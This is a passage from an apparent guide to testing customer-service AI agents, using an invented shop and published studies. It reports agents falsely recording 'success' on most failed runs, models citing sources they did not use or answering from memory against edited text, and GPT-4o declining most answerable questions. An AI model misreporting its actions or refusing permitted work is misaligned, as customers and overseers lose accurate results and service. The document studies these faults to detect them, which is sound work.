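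Advani's second dataset avoids this problem. AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. Classifiers that used only the sequence of calls scored 0.95 on this data, while the best judge scored 0.54. The agents used old models such as GPT-4o, so the rate of false successes may be lower now. Many of the false successes contained calls that read data but none that changed it. That pattern is still useful, and code can easily flag any transcript in which the agent claims a change without a successful call that could have made it.

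A classifier also needs examples from the business where it will work. Classifiers that Advani trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83.

The results for judges may understate how well they would do today, because the newest judge tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none could query the database. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an LLM judge could generally identify claims that the tool calls contradicted, such as an email that mentioned an attached handbook when the call contained no attachment. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that received the final camera images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Judges probably do better when they have direct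 evidence of the result, but a company doesn't need a model to judge whether a refund was made if code can look it up.

### When the record is available, late or missing

Where a company can query the record, code should check it after every important action, in tests and in production. The invented shop's software could hold any message that mentions a refund until it finds the refund record, and return the message to the agent if there is none. For changes to a company's own database, code can run the check before the change becomes final. Zhang and colleagues built software that runs the agent's update provisionally, compares all the resulting changes with the approved ones, and cancels the update if they differ. On 206 public business tasks, the software allowed every correct run and stopped every incorrect change they tested. A company can't cancel a card payment like this once it has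 sent the request to the bank.

Some records arrive late because a refund can take days to settle or the payment provider's response can get lost. Zhang and colleagues use three verdicts: the changes match, they differ, or the evidence is incomplete. A team should report incomplete cases separately, because counting them as passes would hide failed payments. The agent should tell the customer that it has requested the refund and is waiting for confirmation. It shouldn't try again unless it knows the first attempt failed, or the payment system can ignore repeated requests. A scheduled job can recheck the record after one day and after five days, then send anything unresolved to a person. A team can test this before release with a stand-in tool that accepts the refund but delays the record until the conversation is over.

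Other claimed actions leave no record, such as "I've let the warehouse know". The shop agent has no tool for contacting the warehouse, so code can reject that claim by comparing it with the list of tools. If the agent did have such a tool, the best solution would be for the tool to create a record with a reference number. When the result is on the customer's side, such as a phone that should now have a signal, the agent can ask the customer to check. For claims that still can't be verified, people can use a classifier trained on the company's own conversations to decide which transcripts to read first. The classifier shouldn't send corrections to customers by itself, because half of the transcripts it flags could be false alarms.

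## Testing whether the cited policy text supports the answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's site, which said that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

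An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had not explained why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

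Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so we don't know if it used a language model. But an AI agent can easily make the same mistake. The link worked and led to a page on the right subject, so a test that only looked for a relevant link would have passed the reply. Catching the error required comparing the reply's claims with the text of the page.

### Five ways to get the policy wrong

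| Fault | In the invented shop | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right passage | A customer wants to return an intact final-sale scarf. The search returns only the 30-day rule, and the agent promises a refund | Compare the search results with a list of the passages that the scenario requires |
| The passage is out of date | An old help page still gives customers 60 days, and the agent quotes it | Compare the passage's version with the one in force |
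| The passage doesn't support the claim | The agent cites the 30-day rule but counts from the day of the order, not the delivery | Compare the claim with the passage |
| The passage doesn't apply to this customer | The agent cites the exception for faulty final-sale items, but the scarf is intact | Compare the passage's conditions with the customer's records |
| No passage exists | A customer wants to swap her kettle for a blue one. No rule covers exchanges, but the agent offers a free one | Check that the agent declines to answer or transfers her |

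Recording these faults separately is useful because they have different remedies. Better instructions to the model won't help if the search never returns the right passage, and a better search won't help if the policy has no rule on exchanges.

Code can catch outdated passages if `search_policy` returns a version number with each one. It is harder to check whether a passage applies to the customer's case. A checker that receives only the claim "faulty final-sale items are refundable" and the final-sale rule will correctly accept the claim. To determine that the exception for faulty items doesn't apply to the scarf, it also needs the order record and the customer's description.

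### Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer can contain several claims, some right and some wrong, so the test checks each one:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense by itself.
2. Software pairs each claim with the passage or tool result that the agent cited.
3. A person or an LLM judge decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

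Suppose the invented shop's agent writes: "Your kettle arrived nine days ago. You can return items within 30 days of ordering, so I can refund the $64. The money will reach your card within five days."

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived nine days ago | Order record | Supported |
| Customers can return items within 30 days of ordering | Refund policy, first rule | Contradicted, because the 30 days run from delivery |
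| The kettle cost $64 | Order record | Supported |
| The money will arrive within five days | None | Not addressed |

A contradiction usually means the agent misread the passage or read a different version. If the source doesn't address the claim, the agent may have made the claim up or taken it from a passage it didn't cite. A reviewer can identify the cause more quickly if the checker also points to the evidence and names the type of error, as the model trained in *InFi-Check* (2026) does.

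The splitting step can distort the results. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes an answer with citations attached to the single word "novel", which leaves it unclear what they are meant to prove. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means a model answers from documents found by a search.) The same answer cites sources for a title that was already in the question, but none for the fact the user asked about. Citations for details already in the question are easy to get right and inflate the average, so the test should leave out claims that only repeat the customer's question.

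Many businesses don't want to show citations to customers. Their agents can instead store the passage numbers in a field that only the company can read.

### Precision, recall and the share of bad answers

Three measures summarise the results:

- Retrieval recall is the share of the required passages that the search returned. A refund for a faulty $120 final-sale item involves three of the shop's rules, on the 30 days, the $100 limit and final-sale items. If the search returns two of them, retrieval recall is 67%.
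- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that a citation supports.

Suppose the invented shop's team tests 200 answers containing 620 claims. The agent cites one passage for each of 580 claims, and 551 of those passages support their claims. Citation precision is 551/580, or 95.0%, and citation recall is 551/620, or 88.9%.

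That leaves 69 unsupported claims, 40 with no citation and 29 with a citation that fails. In this example they are spread over 52 answers, so 26% of customers received at least one. This share is much higher than the failure rate per claim because the average answer contains about three claims. If the agent wrote six claims per answer with the same recall, and errors were independent, about half of its answers would contain an unsupported claim.

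The team should therefore report the share of answers in which every claim has support. Precision alone can also mislead, because an agent can raise it by citing nothing for its doubtful claims. Some of the 40 uncited claims may still be true, so a reviewer should look for a supporting passage before calling them errors. The team should also consider how much harm each error could do. A wrong estimate of when the money will arrive is annoying, but a wrong promise of a refund may cost the shop the price of the item.

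### How accurate are automatic checkers?

Reading 620 claims by hand takes a long time, so most teams will want software to do the first pass. The main public benchmark for such software is LLM-AggreFact, released in 2024 with a small checker called MiniCheck. It combines 11 sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. One set, RAGTruth, contains errors by models that answered from supplied text. The benchmark scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch, so guessing would give 50%.

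As Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report, the best published score in November 2026 was 79.45%. Their own tool, which combines three commercial models, scored 79.51%, effectively the same. They also tested two of the three models alone. The error rates are more informative than the averages:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, all 11 sets | 81.9% | 77.2% |
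| First model alone, all 11 sets | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Second model alone, all 11 sets | 88.4% | 66.3% |
| GauntletScore, RAGTruth only | 84.9% | 90.8% |

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they ran the test set once on a frozen version and released the verdict for every claim, so others can check the score.

These error rates matter most when most claims are supported. If GauntletScore checked the 580 cited claims from the invented shop at its average rates, it would catch 22 of the 29 bad citations and wrongly flag about 100 of the 551 good ones. Fewer than one in five flags would be right, and measured precision would be 79% instead of the true 95%. With human labels, a team can correct the overall estimate for the checker's errors, as the section on checking graders explains, but it would still need to check each flagged claim before trusting the flag.

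Two results suggest how to get more from a checker. When the two cheaper models in Hobbs and Hinson's test both confidently found a claim supported, the verdict was right 98.7% of the time. Only a fifth of the claims met this condition, but a team could safely skip those and read the rest. Breaking up the text also helped. On summaries of long news articles, the tool caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for the first model alone. The tool was right and that model wrong in 15 cases, and in eight of them the gain came from checking each sentence of the summary separately, which exposed one false detail. The sample is small, but the mechanism is plausible because one wrong number is easy to miss in a mostly correct answer.

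Other benchmarks measure how often models write unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson quote Vectara's leaderboard for October 2026, which tests models on summarising a supplied text. The latest models of four leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. The older GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. Upgrading to a newer model therefore may not make a company's answers better grounded.

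Google's FACTS Grounding test asks for long answers based only on a supplied document. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), version 2 kept the original prompts but updated the judge models. A difference between scores on the two versions may therefore come from the judges. A company that changes its own LLM judge has the same problem and should regrade some old answers with the new judge before comparing results.

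### Changing the source to see if the answer changes

Comparing an answer with the cited passage can't show that the agent used the passage. Thirty days is a common refund period, so a model may produce that figure from its training data alone. If the shop's rule is also 30 days and the agent cites it, the answer is correct and the citation supports it. The problem becomes visible only when the shop shortens the period to 14 days and the agent still says 30.

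*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also influenced it. If the relevant information changes, the answer should change too, or the agent should rely on different evidence. This leads to two simple tests, which the invented shop can run on a copy of its policy:

- Change 30 days to 14, and use a scenario in which the kettle arrived 20 days ago. An agent that relies on the text will refuse the refund, while one that relies on memory will pay it. The original kettle scenario wouldn't work here, because a customer who writes on day nine qualifies under either rule.
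- Delete the 30-day rule. The agent should now say that it can't confirm the refund period, or transfer the customer to a person.

The team should also run each scenario on the unchanged policy. If the agent refuses the day-20 refund under both versions, the refusal is no evidence that it read the new rule.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used the first kind of test on six small open models. They found a number or date that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify still gave the original value. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, even though the passages no longer contained the value. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, so the percentages may be quite different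 for current commercial models. The test needs only the agent's answers, though, so a company can easily run it on whatever model it uses.

Abbas and colleagues at first left the old values in the passage titles, where models could read the answer. This roughly doubled the measured rates. The shop would make the same mistake if it changed the rule but kept the heading "Our 30-day refund promise". The old number may also appear in the agent's instructions, a tool description or the customer's message.

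The new value should be plausible. A 7-billion-parameter model kept the original in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Changing 30 days to 14 days is therefore a fairer test than changing it to 400 days.

Some models also detect the edit. In about a quarter of its results, the largest model reported the false value but also gave the true one and added that the source seemed wrong. The shop should decide in advance how to grade such answers. An agent that refuses the day-20 refund has followed the policy, but it probably shouldn't tell the customer that the policy looks like a mistake.

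Abbas and colleagues found that support checkers couldn't tell whether a model had answered from memory or from the text. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but this can't fully explain the result, because the edits had removed the original value from every passage. For one model, a checker that read only the cited passages gave the 35 answers from memory a higher average score than the answers that followed the text, so it also failed to detect that the numbers didn't match. That checker was a small model built for comparing sentences, and a current LLM judge may do better, but a team should test its own checker on an answer of "30 days" paired with a passage that says 14.

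Using code to compare the numbers in an answer with those in the cited text can cause many false alarms. A rule of this kind in Hobbs and Hinson's tool caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. It is better to have someone read the answer when the numbers don't match than to fail it automatically.

### Citations added after the fact

A model that writes the answer first may then cite any passage with similar wording. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. The researchers copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

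They repeated this with several hundred claims from each of four question sets. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in the three sets based on Wikipedia, but for only 2.9% in RAGTruth, which uses other web text. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall than the model they were built from. All four models had 7 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence of how current commercial agents behave.

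The comparison with unaltered text was essential because it showed that a high citation rate did not mean the added words had caused the citations. In one version of the test, the researchers added the words to passages that the answer already cited for something else. The models cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them, because the researchers had selected only passages that the models already cited. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* had earlier reported rates of 55% to 57% for a much larger model on some passages, but without this comparison, so we can't tell how much of that the added words caused.

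The invented shop can run the same test by adding the words "refund within 30 days" to its page on delivery times. If the agent then cites that page, customers may still get the right answer, but a clerk who checks the citation in a refund dispute won't find the rule there.

### Does the agent decline when the answer is missing?

The deletion test is harder for an agent to pass if related text remains. Most agents will notice when a search returns nothing, but they can mistake a page about final-sale refunds for an answer to a question about ordinary refunds. To train a banking model, *FinRAG-12B* (2026) paired real customer questions with passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer, so the correct reply was "I don't know". The shop can test its agent the same way by deleting only the 30-day rule and leaving everything around it.

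In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) extend this idea beyond missing information. They edit a question or its passages so that the text is ambiguous, contradictory or at the wrong level of detail, or so that the question assumes something false or asks for an opinion that facts can't settle. For the invented shop, a false assumption might be a customer asking how to use her "premium member" refund period when the shop has no premium members.

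Claude Sonnet 4 did best on cases that used a single document, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of them. On cases with several documents, it did so in only 36.1%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%. Declining for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so the rate of inappropriate answers was lower than the failure rate.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested mild edits that left the questions answerable. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have declined, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable questions. A team that ran only deletion tests would have missed these unnecessary refusals and considered the model excellent.

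In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found lower rates with questions from real company systems. When the documents lacked the answer, the best of 13 models declined to answer in 42.7% of cases and the worst in 6.6%. All 13 date from 2025, and newer models probably do better. Explicit instructions about missing information made a statistically significant difference for only two models, so a company shouldn't rely on such instructions to solve this problem.

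### Finding and applying rules in a large knowledge base

The invented shop's five rules would fit in the agent's instructions, but a bank may have hundreds of policy documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation by adding a fictional bank to τ-bench, with 698 documents about its products and internal procedures. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent can't use them unless it finds the right page. A run passes if the final database is correct.

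In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best result, 25.5%. Shi and colleagues then gave each agent exactly the documents it needed, so it didn't have to search for them. The best score rose only to 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5, so most runs failed even when the agent had every relevant rule.

A company can use the same method to find out what to fix. It puts the required passages directly into the agent's context and reruns the failed scenarios. If they pass, the search needs improving. If they still fail, the agent is misapplying the rules, or the rules are unclear.

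Putting all 698 documents in the agent's instructions is not a good substitute for search, as even the best agents passed only about 12% of tasks this way. With no documents, agents still passed about 2% on average, because two of the tasks test whether the agent avoids inventing an answer when the information is missing.

Search quality also depends on the model using the search tool. With the same tool, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the required documents, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off found 28%. A company should therefore measure retrieval recall with the whole agent, since a test of the search engine alone won't include the agent's badly chosen queries.

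Scores have since risen, but the best agents still fail about half of the tasks. In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a later update, GPT-5.5 passes 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched in August to updated tasks and a grader with some errors corrected.

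Sierra also reports that GPT-5.5, the stronger agent, makes about half as many searches as GPT-5.2 but words them more precisely. The strongest agents search again when the customer mentions something new, while the weakest search only once, at the start. The invented shop could test whether its agent searches again by having a customer ask for a change-of-mind refund on a final-sale scarf and, after the agent refuses, add that the scarf has a hole in it.

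### Old versions and conflicting documents

Companies revise their policies, and old versions often remain on help pages and in staff messages. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes questions for which one document replaces another. If the search returns only the old document, the agent cannot detect the conflict and will report outdated information as fact. The test should record which versions the search returned and which one the agent used.

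A test document shouldn't make the problem too easy. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an outdated document passes the quality check only if it has no label such as "archived" or "superseded". Its date is the only sign that it is old, as often happens with a forgotten help page.

The newest document isn't always the right one either. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 60 invented policy topics with four versions each and asks three kinds of question. Suppose the invented shop shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30 on 1 March, for orders delivered from that day. The three questions could be:

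- What is the refund period now?
- What was the refund period for an order delivered on 20 February?
- What is the refund period now, if a recent staff message wrongly says 45 days?

An agent that always uses the newest text would pass the first question and fail the other two.

Models often don't mention a conflict even when they have both texts. In Miao and colleagues' tests, the best model recognised 44.3% of factual conflicts and GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%. All 13 models did better on cases that included instructions for handling conflicting or missing evidence. The cases with and without these instructions also differed in other ways, so the instructions may not explain all of the gap in results, but they are easy to try.

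Removing the conflict before a customer asks is better still. When someone uploads text, the system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares each new piece with similar existing ones and prompts the uploader to resolve any contradiction. It checks again when a search returns several passages. A company could run such a check whenever it changes a policy, and rerun the scenarios that depend on the changed rule.

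### Exceptions on another page

Support checks are weak at finding missing exceptions. Suppose the shop's 30-day return rule is on one page and its final-sale exception is on another. The customer bought her scarf in the final sale, but the agent tells her that she can return it intact within 30 days and cites the first page. That page supports the general rule and doesn't mention the exception, so a checker who reads only that page could miss the error.

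Each scenario should list every passage the agent needs, including exceptions, and the team should report how often the search finds all of them. Average retrieval recall overstates this rate. If the search finds each passage 90% of the time, independently, it will find all three passages needed for a faulty $120 final-sale item only 73% of the time.

Rules on separate pages can also interact. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to request the increase first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, agents recommended a savings account because a linked credit card would raise its interest rate, although another account paid more without the card. The documents described the bonus,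 so each statement about it could be accurate even though the recommendation was wrong. Interactions between products accounted for about 14.5% of the failures the team analysed.

The company can also make such mistakes less likely by editing the policy. If the 30-day rule itself includes the words "except final-sale items", a search that returns the rule will also return the exception.

### True answers that mislead

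An agent can mislead a customer without making any false claim. Suppose she is considering a final-sale scarf and asks whether she can return it if she doesn't like it. The agent replies, "Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery", and cites the rule. The answer has 100% citation precision and recall, but she will probably buy the scarf believing she can return it.

To catch this, the test needs a list of points that the answer must contain. Miao and colleagues calculate an "answer coverage" score from the core and supplementary claims in the documents:

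coverage = 0.7 × share of core claims included + 0.3 × share of supplementary claims included

This is a reasonable way to compare agents, but a weighted average can hide a serious omission. An answer that leaves out one of four core points and includes everything else scores 0.825, even if the missing point is that the customer can't return the scarf. An answer that omits a condition this important should fail the scenario outright.

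The list should also be short, because an agent can get full coverage by reciting the whole policy, which few customers will read. A good rule is to require a condition only if knowing it could change what the customer does. Moffatt's case passes this test, because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied. The agent should also mention the final-sale rule to the customer with the scarf, but needn't mention it to the one with the ordinary kettle.

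## Testing when the agent hands a case to a person

Sometimes the agent should stop and pass the case to a person. When the policy requires this, for example after a customer reports an injury, the scenario has a fixed right answer. In other cases the agent is unsure, and whether it should act or ask a person depends on how often it would be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and what the person's time costs.

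### Fixed triggers

The invented shop's policy lists four reasons for a transfer: an injury, fraud, a legal threat, and a second request for a person. Suppose the policy owner now fills the gap about large refunds by requiring a transfer for a fifth reason, any refund above $100.

The law can add more triggers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention when a company fully automates certain significant decisions about them, such as refusing credit. A dispute over a $64 kettle would rarely qualify. Other rules cover a single sector. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, a British health service standard has since 2016 required GP practices (family doctors) to identify and meet patients' communication needs. The EU AI Act classes emergency patient triage as high-risk and so requires human oversight. None of these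 rules gives every customer a right to deal with a person. A company therefore needs legal advice for its countries and sector, and should turn each duty it finds into a trigger with its own test scenarios.

Most customers want to be able to reach a person, whether or not the law requires it. Davison's *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, in which 87% called this option essential when a company uses generative AI for support. It is less clear how many times a customer should have to ask. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report on AI receptionists in South Yorkshire by the patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, found that each surgery controls this number and the words that put a caller straight through. Many surgeries didn't know they could change such settings. Tests should therefore run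 on the agent as the company has configured it, because a supplier's demonstration may use different settings.

Making transfers easy can lead to long queues for staff. Cellan-Jones, in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, describes a London surgery where patients learned how to force the AI receptionist to put them through to staff, and the telephone queues came back. But the patients did this because the system frustrated them, so making transfers harder would only have hidden the problem.

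### Paired cases

For each trigger, the team writes one case just inside it and one just outside, and keeps everything else the same. For the invented shop, the pairs could be:

| Trigger | The agent must transfer | The agent should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | "The kettle burned my hand" | "The kettle burned out after two days" |
| Fraud | "I never ordered this. Someone has used my card" | "I didn't recognise the charge at first, but it's my kettle" |
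| Legal threat | "You'll be hearing from my lawyer" | "I'm a lawyer, so I've read your refund policy" |
| Large refund | The refund is $100.01 | The refund is $100.00 |
| Request for a person | The customer asks a second time | The customer asks once |

In the injury and legal-threat pairs, both messages deliberately contain the same word. An agent that reacts to "burned" or "lawyer" alone will transfer both customers, and one that ignores such words will keep both. Another useful case describes an injury without any of the obvious words, such as "I picked it up and I've had my hand under the cold tap ever since".

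A pair should count as passed only if the agent gets both cases right. An agent that transfers everybody gets every case in the middle column right but passes no pairs, and one that chooses at random with equal odds passes about a quarter of them.

Some pairs will show that a trigger is vague. It may be unclear whether "Are you a real person?" counts as a request for one, or whether an injury trigger covers a customer's report that the kettle burned her neighbour. The policy owner has to settle these cases, as with any other unclear rule.

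The trigger for a handover shouldn't always come in the first message. In some scenarios, the customer should start by asking for an ordinary refund and mention her burned hand only after the agent has found the order and is close to completing the refund.

### The AI receptionist that could not understand a stroke patient

A handover trigger can't work if the agent doesn't understand the customer. In 2026, a story spread about a 71-year-old British woman who tried five times to book a doctor's appointment after a stroke and couldn't get past her GP surgery's AI receptionist. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) takes these details from an opinion piece by the head of a business-communications company and traces the story to BBC reporting. The Next Web adds that the stroke had left her speech fragmented and weakened her right side. The system, called Emma, told her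 to turn off speakerphone, which she relied on because she had only one hand free to hold the phone. She moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system.

A local watchdog, Healthwatch Rotherham, found that Emma responded badly to regional accents and speech impediments. Its developer, QuantumLoopAI, replied that Emma is trained on many accents, that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, and that over 90% of patients report an improvement. The option to ask for staff doesn't resolve the complaint, because it works only if Emma understands the request. Over 90% of patients could also report an improvement even if Emma failed completely for the small group whose speech it can't follow.

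Corbeels points out that the reporting doesn't establish how often such failures happen. Healthwatch Doncaster heard similar complaints from several patients at more than one surgery, including one who couldn't make herself understood in four separate calls. But people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong, so these complaints don't give a failure rate either.

The case suggests several tests that a company might otherwise leave out:

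- The agent fails to understand the customer twice in a row. It should transfer her without waiting for a request.
- The customer comes back for the third time about the same problem. If the agent starts counting again in each conversation, it may never reach the limit, so the scenario's starting records should contain the earlier attempts.
- The caller has a strong accent or a speech impairment, or uses speakerphone. For a chat agent, the equivalent is a customer who writes in dialect or makes many spelling mistakes. The team should report these results separately, because an average over all customers will hide them.
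- The customer can't do what the agent asks. Healthwatch Doncaster asked suppliers what happens when a caller has no smartphone or internet access, and learned that the system wouldn't put her through automatically, although a surgery could set it to do so.

A company also needs to give customers a way to reach staff that doesn't depend on the agent. The surgeries can keep a list of patients' telephone numbers and always send calls from those numbers straight to a person. But almost no patient knew about the list, and at some surgeries patients could join it only by email or online form. A tester should try to join such a list as a customer would.

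Testers should count it as a failure when a customer gives up. One patient in serious pain called her surgery because she needed to be seen that day. The system kept repeating itself and told her to go to an emergency department. She hung up in tears, but the surgery would count the call as answered in its figures.

### When should an unsure agent ask?

Many cases don't match a fixed trigger for handover. Suppose a customer of the example shop wants to return a final-sale scarf because it has a loose thread. The policy allows refunds for faulty items, but the agent has to judge whether a loose thread is a fault.

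Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. Assume that a person's review costs $6 and always gives the right answer, and that a wrong decision costs the shop $60 on average. If the agent decides for itself, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $60. If it asks, the cost is $6. Asking is cheaper when

$6 < (1 − p) × $60, which is the same as p < 1 − 6/60 = 0.90.

If the agent is 80% likely to be right about the thread, deciding costs $12 on average and it should ask. At 95%, deciding costs $3 and it should go ahead. In general, the agent should escalate when p is below

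1 − (cost of a person ÷ cost of an error).

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error:

| Cost of an error | Escalate when the probability of being right is below |
|---|---|
| $12 | 0.50 |
| $60 | 0.90 |
| $600 | 0.99 |
| $60,000 | 0.9999 |

The last row shows why an injury should always trigger a handover to a person. Nobody can tell whether an agent is 99.9% or 99.99% likely to be right about a single case, so when an error could be that expensive, a fixed rule is safer than relying on an estimate.

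People make mistakes too, which lowers the threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the threshold for a model that can hand its work to a stronger but fallible model, and the same arithmetic applies to a person. When the agent has finished its work and only has to choose between acting and asking, the threshold is the helper's probability of being right minus the cost ratio. If the shop's staff are right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. This accuracy should be measured on the difficult cases that agents pass on, because staff are probably less accurate on those than on ordinary ones.

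The formula also needs an accurate p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that if p is too high or too low by a constant amount, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the shop's agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points, it will act on cases where that chance is only 80%. Each of those cases costs $12 on average, twice as much as asking. A team can check for bias by grouping trials by the agent's reported confidence and comparing that confidence with each group's actual success rate. With 50 trials in the 90% group, the standard error is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a large bias but not a small one.

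### What models do when they are unsure

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models choose to escalate. They used four sets of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. In most runs, the model also got a sentence stating how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that type of case. For example, 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

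The researchers varied the stated accuracy and plotted how often each model escalated. They then fitted a straight line to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The prompts gave no costs, so the last column shows the cost ratio at which each threshold would be right, calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Right if an error costs |
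|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times as much as a person |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even when the stated accuracy is perfect. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold, and two models from the same company could differ by 38 points. If the invented shop switched to a different model, its agent could start escalating far more or far less even with the same instructions. The team should therefore rerun the handover scenarios after every model change.

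The researchers also inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated cases. They removed the sentence about accuracy, measured the escalation rate, and looked up the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. This implied accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. Because such errors can cancel out in an average, a company should check its agent's confidence separately for each kind of case.

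Next, they told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that were right for that ratio:

| Model | Reasoning | No costs stated | Costs stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Minimal | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Medium | 73.2% | 87.1% |

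Stating the costs in the instructions improved both models by 14 to 17 points with reasoning on, but barely helped Qwen with reasoning off. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points even at its minimal setting, which still allows some reasoning. Adding the costs is easy and worth trying, but even the best combination got about one in eight decisions wrong.

Training worked better. After learning from worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which weren't in its training data. But it hadn't learned to judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the sentence about accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It still made the right choice in about 84% of loan and hotel cases overall, but only 48% to 68% when the cost ratio was four to one.

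These results may not carry over exactly to a refund agent. Several of the models are small, none is among the strongest available in December 2026, and every task had only two possible answers. An agent in a real conversation can also ask the customer another question, which may be better than either acting or escalating. The main practical lesson is that someone has to supply figures for the agent's accuracy. The shop's team could measure how often the agent is right about each kind of case, perhaps 98% for delivery dates and 82% for possible faults, and have ordinary code transfer the kinds below 90% to a person.

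### Recall, precision and the share of cases that need a person

Suppose the invented shop tests its agent on 200 handover scenarios. A person must take over in 60 of them, and the agent should finish the other 140 itself.

| | Agent transferred | Agent kept the case |
|---|---|---|
| Person required | 51 | 9 missed escalations |
| No person required | 21 unnecessary escalations | 119 |

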